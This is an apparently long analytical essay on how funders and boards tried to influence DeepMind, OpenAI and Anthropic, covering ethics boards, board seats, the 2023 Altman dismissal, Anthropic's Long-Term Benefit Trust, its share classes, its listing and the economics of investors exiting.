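Jaan Tallinn wanted to influence DeepMind as well as monitor it. According to Semafor, he was sceptical about the danger of AI until March 2009, when he spent four hours with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who warned early and often about AI risk. Tallinn's fund invested in DeepMind's second and third main funding rounds and ended up with about 1% of the company. He also served as a director, according to his profile at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. Peter Thiel, DeepMind's first investor, had given money to Yudkowsky's institute and met one of DeepMind's founders at an event the institute held, but this does not show that he invested for safety reasons.

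Neither Musk nor Tallinn seems to have had a veto over DeepMind's research or its sale. A 1% shareholder can't normally block a takeover, and a director has only one vote. Musk heard at the end of 2013 that Google planned to buy DeepMind. He had argued with Larry Page, Google's co-founder, who saw nothing wrong with machines one day surpassing people. Musk and the investor Luke Nosek tried to raise enough money to stop the deal, and they spent an hour on a call trying to talk Hassabis out of selling. Google announced the purchase in January 2014.

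### The ethics board

As part of the sale, Google promised DeepMind's founders an ethics board, which press reports at the time said would set rules for how Google could use the technology. Isaacson writes that Page agreed to a "safety council" with Musk as a member, which was probably the same body. It met at SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, and was attended by Page, Hassabis, Google's chairman Eric Schmidt, LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman and a few others. Isaacson calls this the council's "first and only meeting", and Musk came away thinking the council was worthless.

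Hassabis had his own complaint about that meeting. According to Sebastian Mallaby's biography of him, as relayed in the LessWrong post *Book review*, he was angry that Musk and Hoffman had learned DeepMind's plans there as invited guests and then used that knowledge in backing OpenAI. So Musk got the information he had wanted and was free to act on it, which he did by funding a competitor. That helped end Hassabis's hope of keeping the best researchers on one team. It also gave Google and DeepMind an obvious reason not to invite outsiders again.

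It is unclear whether the board ever met again in another form. In 2019 The Verge noted that DeepMind had never disclosed who sat on its ethics board or what they did.

Meanwhile, DeepMind's managers were seeking legal independence from Google. Their proposals included a partial spin-out and a legal structure like those used by non-profit groups, according to Singh (2021), in *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report. After years of talks, Google ended the negotiations in late April 2021, and an ethics board staffed mostly by Google executives was to review DeepMind's work instead. *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google* notes that Google was covering DeepMind's large losses and wanted to earn something from its researchers.

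### Why the promise failed

The public stood to gain most from Google's promise of an ethics board, but it was not a party to the sale and had no evident way to enforce the promise in court. Outsiders could not apply much pressure either, because they did not know who was on the board or whether it was meeting. DeepMind's founders did know and could object, but after the sale they worked for Google and spent its money. Their best chance to demand an independent legal structure came in the winter of 2013, when Google wanted the company and they could still refuse to sell.

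Members of an advisory board can at least resign in public. *How to Design an AI Ethics Board* (Schuett, 2023) describes how nine of the eleven members of the ethics board at Axon, which makes Tasers, resigned in 2022 after the company announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting them. The resignations and the reason for them were public. If most of DeepMind's board had resigned, the public might never have known, because it had never learned the members' names. DeepMind's board lacked the public standing that had let Harvard's advisory committee stop a balloon flight.

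A July 2026 commentary, *Demis Hassabis on the new coming age*, holds that Hassabis sold DeepMind to Google in 2014 on the condition that Google would not allow uses such as autonomous weapons. Google has since signed an agreement with the Pentagon. Alex Turner, a researcher who resigned over it, writes in *Why I left Google DeepMind* that it contains no restrictions against "killer robots or mass AI spying". He had sent Hassabis a proposal, which Hassabis passed to senior policy staff, but it went no further before Google signed. Senior managers had insisted that Google would not sign. Turner is hardly neutral, but his account suggests that by then people at DeepMind could only try to persuade Google. Hassabis probably had the best chance of doing so, and he stepped down as Google DeepMind's chief executive in August, Fortune (2026) reported.

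### What Open Philanthropy wanted from OpenAI

Open Philanthropy asked OpenAI for a board seat, a stronger position than an advisory role. OpenAI had approached it about funding safety research, and it proposed a much broader partnership, with $30 million in general support over three years and a board seat for Holden Karnofsky. Open Philanthropy could have restricted the money to safety work, but it gave up control over the spending in return for a say in the rest of what OpenAI did.

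Open Philanthropy (2017) said the case for the grant "hinges on" this partnership. It wanted to be close to a laboratory that was openly trying to build transformative AI, was advancing the state of the art and employed leading researchers. It thought OpenAI and DeepMind fit this description best, and Google already owned DeepMind. If transformative AI arrived within 20 years, Open Philanthropy expected OpenAI to have far more influence over events than groups working only on reducing risk. A relationship would also let the funder respond to situations nobody could foresee in 2017.

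The published case for the grant doesn't discuss acceleration, even though a laboratory that meets those three criteria is also one where extra money is most likely to speed up the whole field. It does discuss a disagreement about openness. When OpenAI launched, it had stressed distributing AI widely, whereas Open Philanthropy thought some breakthroughs might have to stay secret. By 2017 Open Philanthropy no longer knew of any clear disagreement with OpenAI, though it expected new ones.

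Karnofsky and one other director were to jointly oversee OpenAI's safety and governance work. He planned to visit about once a week and to argue for alignment research (work on getting AI systems to do what people intend), analysis of future policy problems and high-quality basic research. He had one vote and no veto, but he also had regular access to the people in charge.

Open Philanthropy disclosed personal ties besides Karnofsky's engagement to Daniela Amodei. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano were both OpenAI researchers who advised Open Philanthropy and lived in Karnofsky's house. Open Philanthropy said it had judged OpenAI to be a leading laboratory largely on its technical advisers' views. Those advisers may well have been right, but at least two of them were partly assessing their own employer.

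Open Philanthropy planned to ask later whether the partnership had led to "concrete differences in OpenAI's activities" and whether the two organisations still agreed on the main risks. Before renewing the grant, it would also ask whether OpenAI was a significant positive force for reducing risk, or whether Open Philanthropy's involvement was helping it become one. The fuller review was due in 2020, but no published version seems to exist. Effective Altruism Forum users who looked for one found only that Open Philanthropy's database listed no later grant to OpenAI. The absence of a later grant is weak evidence that Open Philanthropy was disappointed, because by 2020 OpenAI had a for-profit arm and $1 billion from Microsoft, and no longer needed a foundation's money.

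### The dispute over the grant

Benjamin Hoffman published the first well-argued criticism, *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* (2017), within weeks of the announcement. Some people had called the seat cheap because $30 million was only 3% of the $1 billion that OpenAI's backers had pledged. Hoffman argued that the low price was the problem, because if the money hardly mattered to OpenAI, it must have been getting something else for the seat, most obviously approval from the most prominent funder of AI safety. He expected that a year later, people deciding where to put their own resources would read the grant as an endorsement.

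Readers objected that OpenAI had famous founders and all the recruits it wanted, so it had little need of anyone's approval. One also pointed out that pledged money is not cash in hand, so $30 million might be a large part of what OpenAI could spend. Hoffman answered that this would make things worse, because the grant would then substantially expand an organisation he thought increased the risk.

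The reader was right about the cash, because Open Philanthropy's grant, if paid in full, made up more than a fifth of the $133.2 million that OpenAI received in donations up to 2020. In 2017, both sides had argued mostly as though the share were 3%.

A large share of an organization's funding can still be replaceable. One defender, who had reviewed the 2016 correspondence and questioned Karnofsky about it, thought that without the grant OpenAI would have run short of money earlier and so created its for-profit company before 2019. On this view, the grant may even have slowed things down a little by giving the non-profit more time.

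A critic replied that frontier research depends partly on luck, and that money buys more attempts. Suppose each attempt costs $1 million and has a 1% chance of producing a model impressive enough to attract large investors. The $103 million from OpenAI's other donors would give it a 64% chance of at least one such model, and another $30 million would raise the chance to 74%. These odds are invented, and the grant would add less than ten points if other money would have arrived in time. But the example shows how a grant could speed up a laboratory that would have survived without it. The defender thought OpenAI would have found the money anyway, having watched investors fund a similar company on the basis of a good story and modest milestones. That seems more likely than not, given how well connected OpenAI's founders were.

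There is less evidence about Karnofsky's influence. The same defender said Karnofsky had made room for safety and governance concerns and encouraged OpenAI's leaders to spend time on them, but added that it is hard to show what any director has changed. Another person recalled an Open Philanthropy researcher saying that the seat had led to improvements she couldn't describe because of confidentiality agreements. This account is second-hand, though it may be true. Because of such agreements, a patron that pays for a board seat may never be able to show that it gained any influence.

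In the summer of 2023, OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured to a new alignment team. One commenter took this as proof that the grant had succeeded, though Karnofsky had left the board two years earlier and OpenAI disbanded the team in 2024.

In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel before the crisis of November 2023, Karnofsky agreed that faster progress in AI is bad, other things being equal, because it leaves less time to prepare. He thought it "highly debatable" whether OpenAI had done more harm than good, and guessed that another company in its place would have cared less about the risks. He also wanted people to judge the grant separately from OpenAI, because much of the grant's purpose was to take part in early decisions. His overall verdict is garbled in the circulated transcript. He may have meant that the grant was among Open Philanthropy's better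 ones or somewhere in the middle. He named no decision that his vote had changed.

### The board that dismissed Sam Altman

Karnofsky left OpenAI's board in 2021, the year Daniela and Dario Amodei founded Anthropic with several colleagues. Helen Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University who had once worked at Open Philanthropy, joined the same year. She shared many of Open Philanthropy's concerns, though she did not represent it, and as a board member she had a share of the power it had sought through its own seat.

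Three directors left during 2023, which reduced the board from nine members to six. Of those who remained, Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever worked at OpenAI. The other three were Toner, Adam D'Angelo, who ran Quora, and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur who, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026), had been "cautiously optimistic" when she joined in November 2018. Four votes were now enough to remove the chief executive, so the three outside directors needed the vote of one director who worked at OpenAI.

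That insider was Sutskever, who testified at the 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit that he had been thinking about his concerns for about a year before the board acted, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Toner testified that the process began when he confided in her. In testimony quoted by Newsday, she said there was "no one single cause" but a pattern of behaviour. Robertson and Lopatto report that this pattern included problems with honesty and candour.

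The trial also showed how little the directors had known. Toner learned from screenshots on Twitter that OpenAI had released ChatGPT, and she was not surprised because she was used to the board being poorly informed. A director's right to see company documents is of little use if the director doesn't know what to ask for. The outside directors depended for information on executives who reported to Altman. Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, testified that her concern was about Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026).

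Altman denied this. He testified that there had been "misunderstandings" and that he "was not trying to deceive the board", according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026).

On 17 November 2023 the four directors dismissed him. They said only that he had not been "consistently candid" with them.

| November 2023 | The board | Staff and Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| Friday 17 | Dismissed Altman, removed Brockman as chairman and made Murati interim chief executive | Brockman resigned |
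| Sunday 19 | Replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming site Twitch | Microsoft offered to hire Altman and Brockman |
| Monday 20 | Kept Shear in place | More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned |
| Tuesday 21 | Agreed to reinstate Altman under a new board | Staff stayed |

During those days Altman texted Murati to ask whether things were moving in a good or bad direction. She replied, "Sam this is very bad", in an exchange that was often joked about during the trial, according to Fortune (2026). By Monday both Murati and Sutskever had signed the employees' letter.

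### Legal power and practical power

OpenAI's directors had strong formal powers. The non-profit controlled the company, and its directors chose their own successors. Investors had no vote, and Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion, did not even have an observer on the board. Nobody else could lawfully overrule the directors' dismissal of Sam Altman, but they reversed it themselves.

The directors brought Altman back because they couldn't make anyone work for the new chief executive. If they had held out, the non-profit would have kept OpenAI's name, code and models, but most of the people who knew how to use them would have moved to Microsoft, which already had a licence to much of the technology. Those researchers would then have carried on with similar work at a company with no charitable board above it. A director who cared only about safety could have voted to bring Altman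 back for that reason alone.

Toner reportedly told OpenAI's executives during the crisis that letting the company collapse could be consistent with its mission. This shocked people, but it is a reasonable position for the director of a charity set up to make AI safe. A board that could never accept the loss of the company would have no credible threat against its managers. But Microsoft's offer had removed that option, because OpenAI's research would have continued elsewhere even if the company had collapsed.

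Employees also had money at stake. OpenAI had been arranging for them to sell shares at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion, and the dismissal put that sale in doubt. Toner and McCauley held no shares, but Sutskever did, and ABC7 News reports that by 2026 he put his stake at about $7 billion. Many of the staff admired Altman and had heard no good reason for firing him, so it would be unfair to conclude that they or Sutskever acted for money. But equity, which helps a laboratory recruit, also gave nearly every employee a reason to side with whoever seemed more likely to keep the company growing.

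The directors made their position worse by explaining so little. A pattern of behaviour is hard to describe in a press release, and they may have feared a lawsuit or wanted to protect those who had confided in them. But employees had to choose between a leader they knew and an accusation without examples. Some of the examples came out under oath two and a half years later. If Murati had said in public that weekend what she said at the trial, some employees might have hesitated to sign the letter. Before acting, the board could also have confirmed that its interim chief executive supported the decision and found out what Microsoft would do. But each conversation would have raised the risk that Altman would find out and organise first.

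This board was small and badly informed, and it acted in a hurry, so its failure doesn't prove that a safety-minded board can never remove a popular chief executive. The dismissal also may not have been about safety. The law firm WilmerHale, which the new board hired to investigate, concluded in March 2024 that the directors had acted because they had lost trust in Altman, not because they were concerned about product safety or the pace of development. Two months later, Toner said on a podcast that Altman had several times given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. The two accounts may be compatible, because directors can't oversee safety if they can't rely on what the chief executive tells them.

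The crisis does bear on what Open Philanthropy's grant bought, which was one board vote for a few years. In 2023 four directors, a majority, used a board's strongest power when they dismissed the chief executive, but the decision did not last a week. The day after the dismissal, one defender of the grant wrote that it still looked like a good bet, but worried that Altman and Brockman might start a less careful laboratory, or return and remove the safety-minded directors. The second happened within days.

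Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, and D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, became chairman, and Larry Summers, a former US treasury secretary, also joined. Altman rejoined the board in March 2024. Microsoft, which had learned of the dismissal only just before the public did, got a non-voting observer's seat and gave it up in July 2024.

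## Shareholders, trustees and founders at Anthropic

OpenAI's directors could lawfully dismiss Altman but could not make the dismissal last. By then, Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI and were working on a different design, in which a body of people with no financial stake in the company would choose some of its directors. Anthropic wrote an early version of this body, then called the Long-Term Benefit Committee, into the documents for its first investment round in 2021, so its first investors accepted from the start that someone else would gain power over the board.

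### The first two rounds

Jaan Tallinn led the 2021 round, which raised $124 million. The other investors included Dustin Moskovitz, James McClave, former Google chairman Eric Schmidt and the Center for Emerging Risk Research (now called Polaris Ventures). Anthropic (2021) planned to spend the money on making large AI systems more reliable and easier to interpret, and Dario Amodei expected the company "to concentrate on research in the immediate term".

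Sam Bankman-Fried led a second funding round in 2022, which raised $580 million. He ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and was then a large donor to work on catastrophic risks. His colleagues Caroline Ellison and Nishad Singh also invested, and Tallinn, McClave and the Center invested again.

None of the three best-known backers had a vote on the board. Tallinn had declined a seat, and Moskovitz was an observer. Amodei has since said that he gave Bankman-Fried non-voting shares and kept him off the board. The director closest to these investors was Luke Muehlhauser, who worked at Open Philanthropy and had been recommended by Tallinn. Muehlhauser left the board in May 2024 to focus on his work at Open Philanthropy, Anthropic said when it introduced Jay Kreps, the first director chosen by the trust.

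Anthropic created a board seat for investors who joined in 2023 or later to fill, and Yasmin Razavi of Spark Capital came to hold it.

### How the trust gained its majority

The Long-Term Benefit Trust holds special shares, called Class T, which date from the end of the 2023 round. Its power to elect directors grew in stages. Under the charter in force in 2024, the trustees could elect one director out of five, then two from July 2024 and three from that November. The right to elect a third director was due to begin on 24 May 2027, or eight months after the board determined that Anthropic had raised $6 billion, whichever came first. Anthropic met the fundraising condition first, so the trust became entitled to elect a majority two and a half years before the 2027 date.

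The trustees were slower to use their rights. Kreps joined the board about eight months after the trust was supposed to elect its first director. The board later grew to seven seats, and the trust elects four of them. loops reports that by early October 2026 the trust had filled three of its four seats, with Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan. Kreps had resigned in May, and nobody had replaced him.

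Until September 2026, the charter required either the investors' director or 61% of all directors to approve certain matters listed in a confidential agreement. Even with a majority of three of the five directors, or 60%, the trust would have needed a fourth vote to decide those matters.

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. They were Jason Matheny of RAND, Kanika Bahl of the charity Evidence Action, Neil Buddy Shah of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, and Zach Robinson of Effective Ventures US, a charity in the effective altruism movement. Trustees serve one-year terms, which they can renew without limit. In the 2023 design, as Morley and colleagues describe it, trustees had to consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive before appointing anyone. Zinner (2026) reports in *Anthropic After the IPO* that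 they must now notify a board committee in advance.

By October 2026, Shah was the only one of the original five trustees still serving. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, lists the other current trustees as Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank, Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. A fifth seat was vacant. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California judge whose appointment Anthropic (2026) had announced in January, was no longer on the list.

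These are accomplished people, but none of them made a career in AI safety. Mowshowitz concludes that the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety. This change in membership matters to the early backers because several of the first trustees came from their own small circle. Christiano, for example, had advised Open Philanthropy. The backers had no right to keep such people on the trust, since the trustees choose their own successors.

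### Changing the trust without its consent

Anthropic's stockholders could change the trust without the trustees' agreement. The company called this power a failsafe, needed because the trust's design was experimental. *Maybe Anthropic’s Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* replied that nobody could assess the failsafe without knowing how large the majorities needed to make such a change were or who held the votes.

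Zach Stein-Perlman, who follows AI companies' safety practices, then obtained the charter from the state of Delaware. As he explained in *Anthropic’s Certificate of Incorporation*, stockholders could approve a change to the trust's rights in either of two ways:

| | Until November 2025 | From November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| By group, with every group agreeing | A majority of the founders' voting shares, of the 2021 investors' shares and of other voting preferred stock | 75% of the founders' voting shares, 50% of the 2021 investors' shares and 75% of other voting preferred stock |
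| All together | 75% of general votes | 85% of general votes |

The 2021 investors, acting together, therefore had the formal power to block the first method. They could block the second only if they held more than 15% of all the general votes. This power let them protect the trust from other stockholders, but not tell the trustees or the company what to do.

A change to the charter also needed approval from 75% of the directors, which meant four out of five. Once the trust had elected three directors, at least two of them would have had to agree to any charter change that weakened the trust. Stein-Perlman had at first criticized the arrangement, but after studying the thresholds he tentatively called them reasonable.

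He still could not see the trust agreement, a separate document that governs the trust. loops read the charter as amended in September 2026 and found no way for stockholders to override the trust. Any such power would therefore have to be in the trust agreement, which was still unpublished, as was a voting agreement that might bind the trust in its choice of directors.

### The shares at the listing

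Anthropic changed its structure again when it went public in November 2026. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) sets out five classes of stock:

| Class | Held by | Vote | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | 49.9% of the general vote between them | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Limited matters only | No |
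| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| N | Amazon, Google and other business partners | None, except where the law requires one | Yes |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects four of seven directors | No |

Stockholders elect the other three directors in the general vote, so the founders can fill those seats alone. Issuing more stock does not dilute Class F. By Lichtenberg's figures, each founder also owns about 240 million Class A shares, and the seven together hold roughly a tenth of the company and a majority of the votes on most questions. Anthropic warns buyers of Class A shares that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of any stockholder vote.

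The founders could lose control in two ways. If most of them cannot agree, their share votes in the same proportions as the Class A shares. If fewer than three of them remain in the founders' company for 90 days, the share disappears. The trust has no such condition and would then be the most powerful body left.

The largest outside owners have no general vote either. Zinner puts Amazon at 14.6% of the stock and Google at 13.4%. Anthropic received $91.6 billion from the public offering, after the underwriters exercised their option to buy extra shares, and sold another $26.0 billion of Class N stock to Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron and an arm of the chipmaker TSMC (Anthropic, 2026). Google and AMD had already promised Anthropic financing, and $12.5 billion of what they paid for the Class N stock counted toward the amount they still owed.

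### Can founders and employees overrule the trust?

Mowshowitz's claim that the founders and employees can vote jointly on the trust's powers rests on the October version of the prospectus. The summary at the front of the document is consistent with this, since it says the trust "generally" has authority to elect and remove Anthropic's directors, which leaves room for exceptions. Employees' Class E shares carry votes only on certain limited matters, which Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, describes as specified protections. A joint vote with the founders could well be one of them. But neither account gives the size of the majority required or settles whether anyone else must agree, so the claim is plausible but unconfirmed.

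If it is right, the listing replaced one check on changing the trust with another. In 2024 the first method of changing it required the consent of the 2021 investors, whereas now the founders would need their employees' votes. Employees know the company much better than outside investors, and many joined because they cared about safety. But they also own stock, and at OpenAI more than nine in ten employees sided with the chief executive against the board, so the trust could not count on employees' votes if it had just forced out a popular founder.

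The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reports that the company asked shareholders to approve a new class of shares for the founders, who once more needed the older stockholders' consent. That was probably the last vote in which the early backers could have made a difference.

### Delaying a profitable model

Suppose Anthropic finishes a model, tests suggest it may be dangerous, and a six-month delay would cost $2 billion a month. These figures are invented, but they are not excessive for a company that took in $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

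If Amodei wants the delay, he can order it. A majority of the board could overrule him, but the law lets directors of a public benefit corporation put safety ahead of some profit. Unhappy stockholders can sell, but they cannot elect a new board while the founders stay united. Anthropic could also afford the $12 billion, which is about a tenth of the $117 billion it expected to keep from its share sales. It would still have to pay for computing power during the delay, and Zinner reports that $70.7 billion of its commitments fall due in the year from the end of September.

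The case is harder if Amodei wants to release the model and others want to wait. The trustees cannot order him to wait, because the prospectus gives them no authority over daily management or strategy. They receive advance notice of some actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else, but it is not clear that an ordinary release is one of them. They would have to persuade their four directors to vote to delay the release or replace Amodei, and could remove directors who refused.

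Four votes out of seven are enough for that, provided the trust has filled its seats. In early October it had filled only three of its four, and the other three directors were Razavi and the two Amodeis. If the six had split evenly, the charter would have given Dario Amodei a second vote to break the tie, unless he had a conflict of interest. The trustees can fill the empty seat, although Zinner notes that one of their four choices needs a further approval.

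| | Can order a delay | Can stop a delay | Can replace those who decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | Yes | Yes, unless the board overrules him | No |
| Majority of the board | Yes | Yes | Can replace the chief executive |
| Trust | No | No | Can replace four directors |
| Founders, through Class F | No | No | Can replace three directors |
| Amazon and Google | No | No | No |
| Other stockholders, early backers included | No | No | Only if the founders deadlock or their share lapses |

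Anthropic's governance structure does not mention Tallinn, Moskovitz or the 2021 investors as a group, and any Class A shares they hold carry the same vote as anyone else's. Delaware law also lets stockholders sue if the directors of a public benefit corporation fail to balance profit with its purpose. In a listed company, $2 million of stock is enough to bring such a case. But the law protects directors who made an informed decision without a personal interest in it, unless no person of sound judgement would have approved it. A court would very rarely find that the choice of a release date failed that test.

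Amazon and Google have no votes, but unlike the early backers they are also suppliers, and Anthropic's suppliers have contracts that govern when it can draw on their financing and what happens if it does not pay its rent. A delay that reduced revenue might trigger those terms, though Zinner points out that having such rights does not show that any supplier has used them to pressure the company.

### The arguments over the design

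Anthropic's case for the trust is that an AI company might do great harm to the public, who, unlike customers and workers, cannot bargain with it. The public benefit form allows directors to consider that harm but does not give them a reason to, because normally only stockholders can elect, remove or sue them. Under the trust, trustees elect most of the directors instead. Anthropic expected the trustees to intervene in rare cases where a mistake could be catastrophic, not in everyday business, where it thinks safety and profit usually agree.

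Anthropic defends the founders' share by arguing that outside stockholders might otherwise push the company towards quick returns. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reports that the aim was to insulate the company's leaders from such pressure. In the prospectus, Anthropic calls the co-founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", a phrase quoted in Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026), a reprint of a Reuters report. The arrangement is common; nearly half of the technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock.

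This structure protects founders from impatient investors whether or not the founders are cautious. Popular AI similarly complains that it leaves safety decisions to a small group, whatever the public or customers think. The trust is supposed to guard against founders who lose their caution, so criticisms of its vacancies, unpublished agreements and members' limited experience of AI safety are serious. Some critics also want full-time trustees with their own staff. The trustees can request information and resources from Anthropic, but they have to know what to ask for, as OpenAI's directors learned.

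Legal scholars have so far treated the arrangement as an experiment with an unknown result. Even John Morley of Yale Law School and his co-authors, who helped to design it, call it a modest experiment. In *Anthropic’s Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure*, Frazier (2026) and Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School also discuss the filing as an experiment in corporate governance. The trustees and founders have not yet had a dispute, and as long as they agree, nobody can tell whether the trust has any power over the founders.

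### What Anthropic has done with the money

An investor with no vote might still have influenced the founders by persuasion, but only the founders' conduct could show it. Moskovitz said he had invested to promote safety rather than racing, so it is fair to ask which the company has promoted.

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, Anthropic promised to stop training more capable models if its safeguards fell behind. It dropped that promise in February 2026. Under the new version, it would consider a delay if it were leading AI development and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant. It presented many of the stricter measures as recommendations for the whole industry.

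Anthropic's public position has moved the same way. Reuters describes Amodei as one of the first AI executives to call for a slowdown. But by Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, the only part of the "Pacing the Frontier" proposals that Anthropic will carry out on its own is letting evaluators work inside the company. It will do the rest only if its rivals do the same.

There is a reasonable argument for this, since a developer that slows down alone may hand the lead to a less careful one. But the reason for backing a careful developer was that it would take more care than its rivals before any rule forced them all to. If it will slow down only when everyone does, its extra care on this question consists mostly of arguing for the rule, which may be worth a lot if governments listen.

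The prospectus is harder to reconcile with Moskovitz's aim. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic's core plan is to "close the loop", meaning to have AI systems improve their successors, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't succeed. He also finds that the prospectus mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. Securities lawyers would advise any company to write some of this, since a prospectus has to warn investors about competition and should not lightly promise to forgo profit. But legal caution does not explain the core plan, which describes a race with other companies.

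Anthropic held back its first Claude model in 2022 and delayed Mythos in 2026, both presumably at a financial cost. Neither decision is evidence that its backers changed anything, because the founders cared about safety before they took money from Tallinn. Likewise, investors who had no power to stop the company from dropping its 2023 promise are to blame only insofar as they could have asked for that power when they invested.

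The trust is the most likely example of something the early money made possible. In 2021, Tallinn and his fellow investors accepted a committee that could one day choose directors, which many venture capitalists would have objected to. But the idea seems to have come from the founders, and in 2023 new investors accepted a stronger version in return for a board seat.

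## Leaving: withdrawn grants, sold shares and shares given away

Anthropic's early backers cannot outvote its founders, but they can leave. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that when an organisation people belong to or buy from gets worse, they can leave it (exit) or stay and press it to change (voice).

Managers have more reason to listen to people who might leave. OpenAI's directors took Altman back because most of the staff threatened to leave, though the staff had no formal power over the board. But people who have already left can no longer make that threat, and those who care most about a problem are often the first to go. *Taking Voice Seriously*, a reappraisal of Hirschman's book, argues that leaders respond to unhappy members who can leave easily and to those who cannot leave at all, but less to those in between. Early investors in AI developers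 are often in that middle position, though the argument is partly about public services and applies only loosely to investors. Tallinn was free in principle to leave Anthropic, but he could not easily sell his shares.

### What the recipient loses

A patron who has given money, sat on a board and bought shares can leave in several ways, which affect the recipient very differently.

| Exit | Recipient's cash | Patron's voice | Future profits |
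|---|---|---|---|
| Ending a grant | Loses the unpaid instalments, unless someone replaces them | Usually ends with the money | None involved |
| Resigning a seat | Unchanged | Lost | Unchanged |
| Selling existing shares | Unchanged | Any vote passes to the buyer | Go to the buyer |
| Giving shares away | Unchanged | Any vote passes to the new owner | Go to the new owner |

Of the ways a patron can leave, only ending a grant takes money directly from the work. American health agencies could halt influenza experiments in 2014 because the researchers needed the next payment. Musk's resignation from OpenAI's board in 2018, by contrast, removed a director who disagreed with the others and ended his vote there.

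An employee who resigns withdraws their labour and their voice, and may also attract attention. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic in September 2026 over safety concerns, made headlines around the world. Nolan reports that on the day the company's shares began trading, Coxon spoke to more than 100 protesters outside its San Francisco headquarters. The protesters wanted a ban on using AI systems to build more powerful ones without human direction.

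### How a sale could still hurt the company

A shareholder who sells needs a buyer, and may have to lower the price to find one. If many shareholders sell, the company has to give up a larger stake for each dollar it raises later. Economists call this a rise in its *cost of capital*, the return investors require before they put money in. Some projects then stop being worth funding, and the company grows more slowly.

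The finance professors Berk and van Binsbergen (2025), in *The Impact of Impact Investing*, estimated how large this effect is. They compared a market in which everyone will hold any share with one in which some investors refuse to hold the shares of harmful companies. The formula, which appears in slides for an earlier presentation, Berk and van Binsbergen's *The Impact of Impact Investing* (2023), is approximately

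rise in cost of capital = *M* × *V* × *γ*/(1 − *γ*) × (1 − *ρ*²).

Here *M* is the extra return that investors expect from shares over safe assets, and *V* is the shunned companies' fraction of the stock market. *γ* is the fraction of investors' wealth that belongs to people who refuse to hold those companies' shares, so *γ*/(1 − *γ*) is the ratio of the money that leaves to the money that has to replace it. *ρ* is the correlation between the returns on shunned shares and on all the others. If the two groups rise and fall together, other investors need little inducement to swap one for the other, and at a correlation of 1 the effect disappears.

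With *M* at 6%, *V* at 27%, *γ* at 2% and *ρ* at 0.93, the cost of capital rises by 0.44 basis points. A basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point, so investors who required a return of 8% would now require 8.0044%. If *γ* is 33%, the highest estimate the two professors cite, the rise is only about 11 basis points. The rise would reach a full percentage point only if investors with about 82% of all the wealth refused.

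Berk and van Binsbergen also studied price changes when companies joined or left an index of socially responsible American shares. Joining was associated with a price increase of 0.24%, which they could not distinguish from zero.

Because Anthropic keeps selling new stock, a lower share price might hurt it more than it would most companies. *Anthropic confidentially files for IPO after raising $65 billion* (Fiegerman, 2026) reports that by June 2026 the company had raised that amount at a valuation of $965 billion. Its public offering in November brought in $91.6 billion. If objectors had pushed the offering price down by 0.24%, Anthropic would have received about $220 million less for the same number of shares, which is not enough to change the plans of a company raising that much. Within days of the listing, Anthropic's value fell from $1.76 trillion to nearer $1 trillion, a far larger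 change than the model would predict from any likely boycott.

The formula fits a young private company less well because it assumes a market full of investors who hold many shares and can easily buy more. Anthropic had few willing investors in 2021, so a shareholder selling a large block would have competed with the company for the same buyers. A well-informed investor's departure might also have frightened off others.

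A patron can also decline to buy new shares, which does withhold cash. Berk and van Binsbergen expect this to achieve little when a project looks profitable, because other investors will fund it. They think an investor does more by paying for something worthwhile that nobody else would fund, or by buying enough voting shares to change how a company behaves. Tallinn defended his investment with a specific version of their argument about refusal. Both versions depend on other investors being willing to step in, which was much truer of Anthropic in 2026 than in 2021.

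### When a vote does more than a sale

*Exit versus Voice* (Broccardo, Hart and Zingales, 2022) compares selling shares with voting them. In its model, each company can be clean or dirty, and each investor gives other people's welfare anywhere from no weight to as much weight as their own.

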